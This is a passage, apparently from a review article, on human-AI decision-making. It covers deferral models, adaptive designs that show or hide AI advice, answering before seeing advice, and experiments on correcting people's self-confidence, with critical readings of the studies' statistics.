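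Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduced the number of answers needed from each person to as few as 20. Their program predicts whether each person would be right on images they haven't judged, then uses these predictions as extra training data. In the tests with ten categories of image, each simulated person was always right on eight categories and always wrong on the other two. Real people are rarely so consistent, and 20 answers would give less information about someone who is right 85% of the time on one category and 70% on another.

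### Predicting the response to advice

All these estimates concern how a person would do without the AI's advice. Only some people will change their answer after seeing the advice, so a designer who wants to know whether it will help also has to predict how people will respond to it.

*Decoding AI's Nudge* treats advice as something that changes how much weight people give to each fact. In this study, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) had 202 online workers predict whether patients had diabetes from six facts, such as age and blood glucose. One group worked alone, and its answers provided a model of how people in general weigh the facts. The researchers then estimated how far the AI's advice shifted those weights for each person in the other groups. When the AI's recommendation and confidence appeared with the case, the model was

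P(person says diabetes) = σ((h + s × c × δ) · x)

The list x contains the facts about the patient, and h contains the weights the person would give those facts without the AI. The AI's confidence is c, and s is +1 if the AI recommends a diabetes diagnosis and −1 if it doesn't. The list δ describes how strongly the person responds to the AI, with negative values for someone who tends to do the opposite of what it recommends. The function σ converts the weighted sum from log-odds into a probability.

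Suppose a person working alone has a 30% probability of saying "diabetes", and a fully confident AI recommendation of diabetes would raise their log-odds of saying it by 1. If the AI recommends diabetes with 60% confidence, the probability rises to 44%, so the model still predicts that the person will say no. At 90% confidence, the probability rises to 51%, and the model predicts a yes.

The model predicted 80.0% of the decisions that people made with this kind of advice, compared with 76.8% for the best standard machine-learning method. When people gave an answer before seeing the advice, the figures were 82.5% and 81.2%. When they saw an explanation but no recommendation, the model did slightly worse than the best standard method (71.5% versus 72.8%). Its main advantage was needing few decisions from each person, because it already contained a model of how people in general decide.

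The general model predicted only 67.3% of the decisions that people made alone. Many people who have an AI follow its advice, so knowing the advice makes their decisions much easier to predict, even though the people themselves are probably no easier to understand. A model that predicts assisted decisions well may therefore still be poor at estimating who is more likely to be right.

A simpler approach is to estimate only how often people take advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) calls this the adherence level, and lets the AI withhold advice when that is the better choice. *When not to help* (2025) assumes that the AI is always right, so a person who would be right 60% of the time alone and follows half of the advice would be right 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the time. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, the person would be right 65% of the time. Both calculations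 assume that people are no more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice.

Personal models also take time to build. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) presents a method that fits advice to a person's past decisions and their tolerance for recommendations that contradict them, and it lists the time and effort of modelling each person as a problem for future work. Ma and colleagues' method requires each person to make 20 unaided decisions and spend a session editing rules, and they would have to repeat both whenever their way of deciding changed.

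Companies could manipulate people by using models of how they make decisions, just as they could by altering confidence scores. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) trains a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the AI's prediction and the AI's explanation, then uses the network to alter the explanations.

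## What happens when people learn who is more likely to be right?

Ma and colleagues tested three ways to use estimates of how likely the person and the AI each are to be right. One design shows the person both estimates. The other two hide the estimates and use them to determine when, or whether, the person sees the AI's answer.

### Three ways to use the estimates

In Direct Display, two gauges appear next to the case, one showing the person's estimated chance of being right and the other showing the AI's. A sentence above the gauges states which chance is higher, and the AI's recommendation appears below them. The person decides how to interpret the comparison.

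Adaptive Workflow shows the AI's recommendation straight away if the AI is more likely to be right. If the person is more likely to be right, they have to answer before they see the recommendation, and can then change their answer.

In Adaptive Recommendation, people see the AI's prediction only if the AI is more likely to be right than they are. They always see an explanation of the prediction, which Ma and colleagues generated with LIME, a method that estimates how much each fact contributed to a prediction.

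| Design | Person 82% likely to be right, AI 75% | Person 55% likely to be right, AI 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Display | Both figures and the AI's answer | Both figures and the AI's answer |
| Adaptive Workflow | The AI's answer, after the person has given their own | The AI's answer at once |
| Adaptive Recommendation | An explanation only | An explanation and the AI's answer |

People who see an answer before thinking about a question tend to stay close to it and look less hard for alternatives. Designers usually try to prevent this effect, called anchoring, but Ma and colleagues use it deliberately by showing the AI's answer immediately when the person would do well to follow it. In other cases they use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can take advice. One form requires people to answer first, and a stronger form doesn't show them the AI's answer at all.

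When Ma and colleagues hid the AI's recommendation, they still showed its explanation, because hiding both would have left the person with no help. They cite research by Gajos and Mamykina in which people thought more for themselves when they saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation. But a LIME explanation usually shows which answer each fact supports, so an attentive person could often guess the hidden recommendation.

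### A gain of less than one profile in 20

Ma and colleagues recruited 300 US residents with university degrees for the income task and kept 289 of the 293 complete submissions after checking that participants had read the instructions. As in the earlier test, everyone judged 20 profiles alone and edited their rules, then judged another 20. For this second batch, three groups used the new designs, one saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and one worked alone. Each group had 56 to 59 people. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 profiles, and nobody learned the right answers during the task.

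| Group | Final accuracy | p-value against the AI confidence group | Disagreements settled correctly (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 72.1% | – | 53% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% | – | 53% |
| Direct Display | 75.8% | .078 | 66% |
| Adaptive Workflow | 76.7% | .027 | 69% |
| Adaptive Recommendation | 75.4% | .078 | 64% |

The last column roughly estimates, from people's final accuracy, how many of their disagreements with the AI they settled correctly. It assumes they kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed. People who worked alone got about 11 of the 14 profiles right where the AI was right, and about three of the six where it was wrong, so a typical person and the AI disagreed on about six profiles.

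Only Adaptive Workflow did significantly better than AI confidence at the usual 5% level. Its advantage was 4.7 percentage points, or slightly less than one profile in 20, though the variation in individual results suggests that the true figure could be from about 1 to 8 points. The results for the three designs were too close to rank them.

In many settings, relying on AI more appropriately may add a few points at most. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) analyzes data on workers using two language models. It estimates that calibrating the workers' trust would recover about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

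These small gains can't come just from a change in how often people followed the AI. If people had followed it without regard to whether it was right, their accuracy would have been between the AI's 70% and the roughly 72% of people who worked alone. Unless the groups differed by chance, the designs must have helped people tell good advice from bad or think harder about the profiles.

### Resisting wrong advice

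The improvement came from the six profiles on which the AI was wrong. People agreed with its wrong answers less often in Adaptive Workflow (p = .017) and Adaptive Recommendation (p < .001) than when they saw the AI's confidence. The reduction with Direct Display was only marginally significant (p = .07). When the AI was right, agreement didn't differ significantly between the new designs and showing the AI's confidence. Ma and colleagues think this was because people working alone already gave the same answer as the AI on 80% of those profiles, which left little room for agreement to rise.

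The AI's confidence was misleading on eight of the 20 profiles. The AI was wrong on two of the ten profiles where its confidence was above 70%, and right on six of the ten where it was below 70%. On these eight profiles, people were more accurate with Direct Display (p = .002) and Adaptive Workflow (p = .006) than with AI confidence alone.

The benefit in those results came from only two profiles, on which the AI was confident but wrong. On the six profiles where the AI was unsure but right, people shown AI confidence were already over 90% accurate, and neither design made a detectable difference. Direct Display detectably improved on AI confidence only for the two confident mistakes. Because everyone judged the same 20 profiles, recruiting more participants would not show whether Direct Display also helps with other confident mistakes.

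Hiding the recommendation worked best when the AI was unsure and wrong. But on the six profiles where the AI was unsure but right, people with Adaptive Recommendation were less accurate than those who saw the AI's confidence (p = .032). Ma and colleagues write that their designs reduced overreliance "without causing under-trust", which seems inconsistent with this result. They suggest elsewhere that people who often couldn't see the AI's answer got used to working without it, and may have become sceptical of it even when it appeared.

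### Did the system need to know about the person?

Ma and colleagues credit the improvement to their estimates of each person's chance of being right, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the estimates from the effect of how the designs used them.

Their earlier test compared the estimates with a simple rule that uses the AI's answer when its confidence is above 70% and the person's answer otherwise. Based on that test, always following the estimates in this experiment would give about 79% accuracy, and always following the rule would give about 76%.

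People were about 76% accurate with all three designs. They might therefore have done just as well with a design that wasn't tailored to them and only changed its behaviour when the AI's confidence fell below 70%. People who saw the AI's confidence could have applied this rule themselves, but their accuracy of 72% suggests that they didn't. Perhaps the new designs succeeded because they gave people a clear cue to trust themselves or the AI, whereas people who see a confidence score have to work out which to trust.

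A group whose workflow depended only on the AI's confidence would have tested this possibility. The experiment also had no group that always had to answer first, so some of Adaptive Workflow's benefit could come from answering first, regardless of who was more likely to be right. Only Adaptive Recommendation included explanations. Because no group saw explanations with every recommendation, we can't tell how much of Adaptive Recommendation's effect came from hiding the answer.

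### Asking everyone to answer first

Other studies have required people to always answer before they see the AI's advice, with conflicting results. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that answering first reduced overreliance more than showing the advice immediately with an explanation. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who read an image first were less likely to agree with the AI.

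Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They had 298 people act as staff in a student support office and predict whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. About half saw the AI's prediction with the student's record, and the rest made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The AI was wrong about four of the 15 students. People who answered first were more likely to end up agreeing with its wrong predictions, whether or not they saw explanations. An effect of this size would raise a 50% rate of agreement with wrong predictions to about 61%.

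People who had already spent time on a case seemed more open to the AI's view, although Spillner and colleagues had expected those who didn't care much about the task to stick to their first answer. The AI was a simulation with randomly placed mistakes, and participants received a flat fee, so the result might differ with a real model and real consequences. Still, given this finding, designers can't assume that an initial answer protects people from bad advice. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low, a comparison missing from Ma and colleagues' experiment.

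Answering first can also make people reject good advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, its answer appeared only after the person had given a different one. People followed it less often than when it appeared with the photographs. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice but less confident when they accepted right advice, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

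With an AI this accurate, general scepticism leads to more mistakes. In a set of 40 pairs, the AI is right on 37 and wrong on three. If people rejected a random tenth of its answers, they would avoid 0.3 mistakes on average and make 3.7 new ones. This is a reason to ask people to answer first only in selected cases, as Adaptive Workflow does, because sticking to their own answer does less harm when they are more likely than the AI to be right.

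People may be less likely to abandon their first answer when they feel surer of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. Each additional point of confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation. Judging from the test statistics, the study had only about 27 participants. They all went through the same steps, so the study can't show whether they would have followed the AI more if they had seen its answer from the start.

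Answering first may not make people think harder, either. In Li and colleagues' diabetes experiment, people working alone took an average of 4.6 seconds per decision, those who saw the AI's advice immediately took 5.0 seconds, and those who answered before seeing it took 9.9 seconds. The last figure is about the sum of the other two, so people may have made two quick decisions instead of one careful one. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 30 of the 56 people who used Adaptive Workflow said that deciding first made them think more about the task, while 26 said that the order had little influence on them.

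### Giving people more time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tried to weaken anchoring in a different way. People always saw the AI's prediction immediately, but they had more time to consider it when the AI was unsure. The idea comes from research suggesting that people adjust too little from an anchor because adjusting further takes effort. More time should help them notice when the anchor is wrong.

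In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI. Each person had 10 seconds for some students and 15, 20 or 25 seconds for others. The researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions to create obvious errors. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with only about 10% of the AI's other predictions, however long they had.

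More time on every case would be costly, and unhelpful where people should simply accept the AI's answer. Rastogi and colleagues therefore describe the accuracy of the person and the AI together as

P(right) = Aᵣ × q + (1 − A_w) × (1 − q)

Here q is the chance that the AI is right, and Aᵣ and A_w are how often people agree with it when it is right and when it is wrong. Giving people extra time should lower both Aᵣ and A_w, which improves accuracy when q is low and reduces it when q is high. If more time never reduces accuracy on low-confidence cases and never improves it on high-confidence ones, the best plan is to give high-confidence cases as little time as possible and use the rest for low-confidence cases.

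The second experiment tested this plan with 479 participants, using 40 students as cases. The AI's confidence was at least 75% for half of the students and lower for the rest. Participants saw three useful facts about each student that the AI did not have, so they had a real chance of correcting it.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy on all 40 students | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong |
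|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time varied at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure, with its confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time made almost no difference unless people knew the reason for it. People who had extra time and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high were better at rejecting its low-confidence wrong answers than the other groups with an AI (p = .003). But they were still 18 points less accurate on the students in those cases than people who had never seen the AI's predictions, and the improvement was too limited to raise their overall accuracy significantly.

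Everyone in the experiment who saw the "low" and "high" labels also had their time adjusted, so the labels alone might have produced the whole improvement. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

The plan also affected high-confidence cases, which it was not meant to change. People who got extra time on low-confidence cases without being told why agreed with 84% of the AI's high-confidence predictions, compared with about 88% in the groups whose time did not depend on confidence. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that long pauses on only the doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was. If so, when a design changes without explanation, people may draw conclusions the designer did not intend.

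### Reassurance and control

Direct Display does give an explanation, but many people didn't use it as intended. Of the 59 people who saw both figures, 19 (32%) said they followed whichever was higher, and 15 (25%) ignored them. Ten used the figures as a prompt to reconsider, nine consulted them only when they disagreed with the AI, and six only when they felt unsure. When asked what they thought of the figures, 14 people (23%) doubted that the system could judge their ability, including one who said, "It was just a guess."

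Their doubts were reasonable, since the estimates are sometimes wrong. One participant said that seeing a higher estimate for herself than for the AI "confirmed my opinion", which helps only when that opinion is right. Five participants said that low estimates made them less confident.

Comparing the person's and the AI's chances of being right doesn't help when both are wrong. On the 20 profiles, a typical person and the AI agreed about 14 times, and both were wrong in nearly three of those. Ma and colleagues warn that Adaptive Workflow may make this problem worse, because someone who commits to an answer and then sees the AI agree will feel sure of it. Their system could sometimes predict the problem, since it estimates both what the person will answer and how likely they are to be right. Ma and colleagues suggest that the AI should challenge the person to think again when the system predicts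 that both will give the same answer and neither is likely to be right.

The designs also differ in how much control they give people. Direct Display lets people see the comparison and reject it, while the other two designs hide the figures, so people may not notice when the system has misjudged them. Ma and colleagues nevertheless recommend considering these indirect designs, which avoid showing precise percentages. Participants found the estimates of their own ability more acceptable in Adaptive Workflow than in Direct Display, and the autonomy they reported did not differ significantly.

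A design can steer people even when they feel in control. Adaptive Workflow relies on anchoring to make people follow the AI, and one participant said that when the AI's recommendation came first, "I more or less yielded to the AI's judgment." This is useful if the AI is right, but it means the person does less of the checking they are there to do.

Hiding a recommendation is harder to justify when the person is responsible for the result. A doctor who missed a cancer would want to know that the AI had flagged it, even if the system had estimated that the doctor was more likely to be right. One compromise is to hide the AI's answer until the person asks for it. Kokje and colleagues also tested this, and people followed the AI's answer more often when they had requested it. Overall accuracy again did not change significantly.

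### Other ways to settle a disagreement

Later studies have varied what people see, or when they see it, but have not repeated Ma and colleagues' comparison of the person's and the AI's chances of being right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser's interface. People relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its confidence or got questions from it about the case. Asking them to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference. Charts of past performance seemed to make people follow the AI more, even when it was wrong, so a record of who has done well may not be enough to help people decide whom to believe in a particular case.

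A system can also adapt to how much the person trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Decisions were worse when trust was very high or very low, and the paper proposes changing how the AI presents its advice at either extreme. A system that does this doesn't need to estimate the person's accuracy on each case, but trust alone doesn't show whether a particular recommendation should be followed.

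*Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the decision away from the person who disagrees with the AI. The person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of this arrangement is

pq + [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] × p

The first term covers cases where the people and the AI are both right from the start, and the bracketed term is the chance that they disagree. If each is right 70% of the time, they disagree on 42% of cases and the final accuracy is 78.4%. One person advised by an AI can match that accuracy only by settling 70% of disagreements correctly. By the rough calculation above, people shown the AI's confidence settled 53% correctly, and those with Adaptive Workflow came close to 70%.

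The paper finds this arrangement more accurate than using the AI as an adviser, but the formula probably overstates the arrangement's accuracy in a task such as predicting incomes. The profiles on which a person and the AI disagree tend to be hard, so a second person would be right less often on them than on the whole set. The arrangement also needs that second person for every disagreement, which is more than four cases in ten in this example.

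## Can people's confidence in themselves be corrected?

Someone who disagrees with an AI compares its confidence with their own, so an error in either can lead them to choose the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues built their 2023 system to estimate each person's chance of being right because people's own estimates were unreliable. Another approach is to improve those estimates.

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, shows 70% confidence, and makes errors unrelated to those of its users. One person is right 60% of the time but feels 80% sure, so she keeps her answer whenever they disagree. She is right in 39% of those disagreements, but would be right in 61% if she switched to the AI's answer. Another person is right 80% of the time but feels only 60% sure, so he switches whenever they disagree. He is right in 37% of those disagreements, but would be right in 63% if he kept his own answer.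 The AI's confidence is accurate in both cases, so improving the confidence score would not help either person.

People seem to rely on AI less when they are more confident in themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students disagreed with an AI a total of 206 times. They adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of the disagreements where their self-confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and in 35.9% of those where it was at the highest. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they warn that confident students did not necessarily rely on the AI more appropriately.

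*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 121 online workers in the UK. They read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice 23.2% of the time if their self-confidence was above the median and 42.3% of the time if it was below. The AI's stated accuracy was 51% or 80%, chosen at random for each prediction. Less confident people accepted 39.8% of the advice when the stated accuracy was 51%, which was more than the 29.8% that more confident people accepted when it was 80%.

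Self-confidence also appears to matter separately from trust. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who were more confident in themselves handed fewer tasks to an AI, even after the researchers adjusted for how accurate people believed the AI to be. None of these studies tested the effect of changing people's self-confidence, so differences in skill or case difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

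### Four combinations of confidence and correctness

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) classifies a person's first answer by whether it is right and whether the person is confident in it. The table shows what is likely to happen when there are two possible answers and the AI gives the one the person didn't choose.

| The person's first answer | Likely response to the AI | Likely error |
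|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | Keeps the answer | None |
| Confident and wrong | Keeps the answer | Underreliance: rejects right advice |
| Unsure and right | Switches | Overreliance: accepts wrong advice |
| Unsure and wrong | Switches | None |

The AI's confidence can mislead people too. A person who is unsure of a correct answer will find it especially hard to resist an AI that is confident in a wrong one. Someone confident in a wrong answer also has little reason to listen when the AI is right but unsure.

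Ma and colleagues call a confident wrong answer overconfident and an unsure right answer underconfident. These labels are too harsh for single answers, because even well-calibrated people are sometimes wrong when they feel confident and right when they feel unsure. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person is 90% sure of each of 50 answers and 60% sure of each of another 50, and gets 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right. If anything above 75% counts as confident, the five wrong answers in the first group are "overconfident" and the 30 right answers in the second are "underconfident", for a total of 35 out of 100.

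### Calibration and reliance

In their first study, Ma and colleagues asked 94 people to predict incomes for 20 profiles. For each profile, participants gave an answer, rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. About half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 profiles.

People whose confidence was further from their accuracy underrelied on the AI more (a correlation of 0.404) and also overrelied on it more (0.343). When people disagreed with the AI, they also made more final errors if their confidence did not match their correctness (the middle rows of the table). Seeing the AI's confidence lowered overreliance but raised underreliance, and it did not make people better calibrated or more accurate.

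The two correlations don't show that poor calibration causes poor reliance, because differences in skill could produce both. Ma and colleagues counted underreliance whenever a person's final answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, and overreliance whenever both were wrong. Someone who is bad at predicting incomes will therefore score badly on both measures even if they ignore the AI. Unless they realise how bad they are, they will also be poorly calibrated.

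### Three ways to correct self-confidence

The second study tested three methods on 241 people who predicted incomes without an AI. They first judged 10 profiles without any of the methods, then another 20 with one method or none.

The first method, Think the Opposite, made people look for reasons they might be wrong before they rated their confidence. They had to say which facts about the stranger pointed to the other answer, and what the most likely reason would be if their prediction turned out to be wrong.

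In Thinking in Bets, people received 200 coins and could bet up to ten on each prediction. They gained the amount they bet if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. At the end, 200 coins were worth $1.

The third method, Calibration Status Feedback, added a practice session of 20 profiles. After each one, people learned the right answer and whether their confidence had matched it. They then saw a summary of their accuracy and average confidence, with a chart comparing the two at different levels of confidence. They received no feedback during the main task.

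| Method | Better calibrated than people with no help? | More accurate? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the Opposite | Yes | Yes | More mentally demanding and complex |
| Thinking in Bets | No significant difference | Yes | Needs stakes, which may not suit serious decisions |
| Calibration Status Feedback | Yes | Yes | Needs extra time and cases with known answers |

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting didn't improve calibration because losing coins wasn't painful enough. The betting rules may also have contributed. Someone who is 60% sure and bets ten coins can expect to gain two, and someone who is 90% sure can expect to gain eight. Both do best on average by betting the maximum, so they have little reason to work out how sure they are. Paying people more for a lower Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, would reward honest and accurate confidence.

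People couldn't tell that the methods had worked. Those who received no help were worse calibrated than those who used Think the Opposite or received feedback, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate. Designers who ask users whether they need help with their confidence may therefore miss those who need it most.

It isn't clear how much the methods changed people's confidence, because all three also raised accuracy. Someone who is 78% confident and 70% accurate has a gap of eight points. If practice raises their accuracy to 75%, the gap falls to three points even if their confidence stays the same. This is a particular problem for the feedback method, which taught people the right answers to 20 extra profiles. A comparison group that saw those answers without any feedback on its confidence would have shown how much of the benefit came from practice.

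### Adding calibration to AI advice

For the third study, Ma and colleagues chose the feedback method because it improved calibration without making the task more unpleasant. Of the 117 participants, 57 completed the feedback session and 60 did only a few demonstration tasks. Everyone then predicted incomes with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence.

People who had received feedback were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. Underreliance fell, and their final accuracy was higher than the other group's. Overreliance did not change significantly.

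Much of the improvement came before the AI gave any advice. People who had received feedback got 78% of their first answers right, which was better than the AI. Their final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones. Their better first answers also help explain the fall in underreliance, because someone who gets more profiles right alone will make fewer errors on the profiles where the AI is right.

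Accuracy when people and the AI disagreed is a fairer test, since it depends less on how many profiles people get right by themselves. It did not differ significantly between the two groups. So the study gives good evidence that a feedback session makes people better at predicting incomes, but little evidence that it helps them choose between their own answer and the AI's.

The session even increased errors in some cases. People who had received feedback became more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. As a result, they made fewer errors than the other group when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more errors when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

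Such cases are common even when the AI is well calibrated. In the first study, the AI was wrong on one of the ten profiles where its confidence was high and right on six of the ten where it was low, so its confidence was misleading on seven of the 20. Ma and colleagues argue that calibrating people's confidence should still do more good than harm, because the misleading cases are a minority. They also recommend checking the AI's calibration before trying to improve people's.

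The feedback method is practical only where someone can collect cases with known answers. All three methods were tested on lay people doing a low-risk task. An experienced doctor's confidence may be harder to correct, or may need less correction.

### How the AI's confidence changes people's own

Working with an AI may change how sure people feel, even if they start out well calibrated. Li and colleagues had 270 people predict incomes for 40 profiles before working with an AI, 40 while working with it and 40 after that. People's confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it afterwards. The AI was well calibrated, as it was right on 32 of its 40 profiles and its average confidence was 80.4%.

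The researchers gave the AI three roles. For some people, it was an adviser. For others, it was a partner, and the final answer came from whichever of the two was more confident. The rest gave their own answers and saw the AI's, which was always final. Half of the people in each group learned after every profile whether they had been right.

The three roles did not differ significantly in their effect, so watching the AI may be enough to cause the shift. Among people who received no feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.53 standard deviations while the AI was present, and was still 0.41 smaller afterwards. Among people who received feedback, the gap shrank by 0.32 while the AI was present, and the 0.18 reduction that remained afterwards was not statistically significant.

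The shift did not happen because people's own answers improved. Without the AI's help, they were right on about 64% of profiles, and this did not change significantly across the three stages. Someone who is right 64% of the time becomes more overconfident when their confidence rises from 74% to 78%, even if that brings it closer to the AI's.

During the stage with the AI, most participants (201 of 270) were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence towards the AI's made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the same shift improved their calibration. The other 44 were underconfident and less confident than the AI, so a small shift helped them, but a large one could make them overconfident.

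Li and colleagues base this conclusion on how people compared with the AI and how calibration varied from person to person. They don't report a direct comparison of calibration before and after, or whether people were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

In the adviser group, people with worse calibration rejected right advice more often (r = 0.335), accepted wrong advice less often (r = −0.234) and had lower final accuracy (r = −0.215). Overconfidence would produce this pattern, because it makes people stick to their own answers. The link with final accuracy was stronger in the partner group (r = −0.425), where the more confident answer automatically became the final answer, so an overconfident person could overrule a better one. Less skilled people would tend to have both worse calibration and worse results, so these correlations don't prove that the shift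 towards the AI's confidence reduced accuracy.

It also isn't certain that people were copying the AI's confidence. Everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence, and most people started below it, so anything that made them feel surer would have brought their confidence closer to the AI's. Some people who started above the AI did become less confident, but unusually high ratings often fall when people are asked again. Adding a second AI with an average confidence of 60% would have been a better test, because copying it would have made most people less confident.

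Even so, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) calls the transfer of confidence from AI to people a robust mechanism. The two studies it cites, this experiment and one on overreliance on AI advice in risky decisions, are not enough to support that claim. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), working with an AI that sometimes declined to answer had no detectable effect on how confident people were in their own first answers. This doesn't contradict the result of Li and colleagues, because declining to answer is a different signal from a confidence score, but it suggests that not every sign of an AI's uncertainty changes people's confidence in themselves.

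In the third study by Ma and colleagues, people were still better calibrated after the feedback session while working with the AI, so seeing its confidence did not undo the session's effect. But the AI's average confidence was probably about 75%, close to the 78% accuracy of people's first answers, so their calibration would have suffered little if their own confidence had moved towards the AI's. The danger is greater when an AI is much more accurate than the person and shows high confidence, because a person whose confidence moves towards the AI's may then become overconfident, even if the AI's confidence matches its own accuracy.

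### Confidence after advice from a chatbot

Chatbots often give advice without a confidence score. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and rate their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each plan. Everyone who saw advice for a given event saw the same GPT-4 text, though the formatting could differ.

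In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they chose to see it for 81% of the events. They asked for it less often when they were confident in themselves and more often when they were confident in the AI. Self-confidence rose more among people who declined the advice, but this could be because they already differed from the people who accepted it.

The second study therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on the middle two of four events, or on none. Average self-confidence after the task did not differ between the groups (p = .999). The advice only weakened the link between confidence before and after the task (p = .042), which suggests that it raised the confidence of people who started low and reduced that of people who started high. These results are weak evidence for Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that receiving advice boosts people's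 confidence in themselves.

The advice also did not affect how confident people felt about planning the fourth event, which they all planned alone. The income experiment did find a lasting shift, but its 40 predictions with a confidence score may have had more influence than two pieces of advice without one. Confidence in planning a camping trip may also be only weakly related to confidence in planning a dinner party.

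The results on calibration were also mixed. In the first study, people who asked for advice tended to produce less complete plans when they were more confident in themselves. In the second, more confident people produced more complete plans, and receiving advice did not detectably change this relationship. The poor calibration in the first study may therefore have been due to which people chose to ask for advice, rather than the advice itself.

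The advice did make people miss things. In the second study, Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People who saw the advice included 17.9% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for people who planned alone. But their plans covered more of the steps in a model answer overall (55.5% compared with 43.5%), so they had little reason to suspect that anything was missing. A chatbot's answer can improve a person's work while also leading them to leave out things they would have thought of on their own.

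Feedback may help people use a chatbot better even when it isn't about their confidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant. Some saw messages about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer, and improved their results on a later test without the AI. The experiment was about learning a skill and didn't test whether people could recognise wrong advice.

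### Raising or lowering confidence on purpose

If an AI's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves, designers could try to use that effect to adjust people's confidence. Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident people with less confident AIs, though they haven't tested it. Takayanagi and colleagues propose setting a person's confidence to whatever level would produce the best decision, even if it doesn't match the person's accuracy. They report that this could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%.

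When the AI was right and people disagreed with it, those with low self-confidence accepted its advice 41.2% of the time, which is 47.6% more often than those with high self-confidence, who accepted it 27.9% of the time. The 47.6% is a difference in how often the two groups accepted correct advice, not a gain in accuracy, and it doesn't come from an experiment that changed anyone's confidence. Takayanagi and colleagues assume that lowering a confident person's self-confidence would make them behave like someone who was unsure to begin with.

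The benefit also depends on knowing when the AI is right. When the AI was wrong, people with high self-confidence accepted its advice 20.9% of the time, and those with low self-confidence accepted it 43.2% of the time. Suppose a confident person disagrees with the AI on eight cases, and the AI is right on four of them. Lowering the person's confidence on only those four would add about half a right answer on average, but a system that could identify those four could also tell the person the answer. Lowering it on all eight would reduce the number of right answers by about a third of an answer on average, because the person would also accept more wrong advice.

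Takayanagi and colleagues rewrote each earnings summary in a positive, neutral or negative tone without changing the facts, and people made more confident predictions when the tone was positive or negative than when it was neutral. They suggest editing the tone of a summary to make an expert more confident when an AI is likely to be wrong. A further problem with this approach is that an investor reading the summary would feel surer without having learned anything new, and would have no way of knowing why.

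## Why can an accurate confidence score still lead a rational person astray?

A careful person can still make the wrong decision by combining an AI's confidence with their own, even when the AI's confidence matches its accuracy and the person's confidence rises with the true likelihood of the outcome. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved this in 2023 for decisions with two options and two possible outcomes. It can happen because a calibrated score is accurate only on average. Among all cases with a score of 60%, the outcome occurs 60% of the time, but the person was already fairly sure about some of those cases and doubtful about others, and the rate within each group can be far from 60%.

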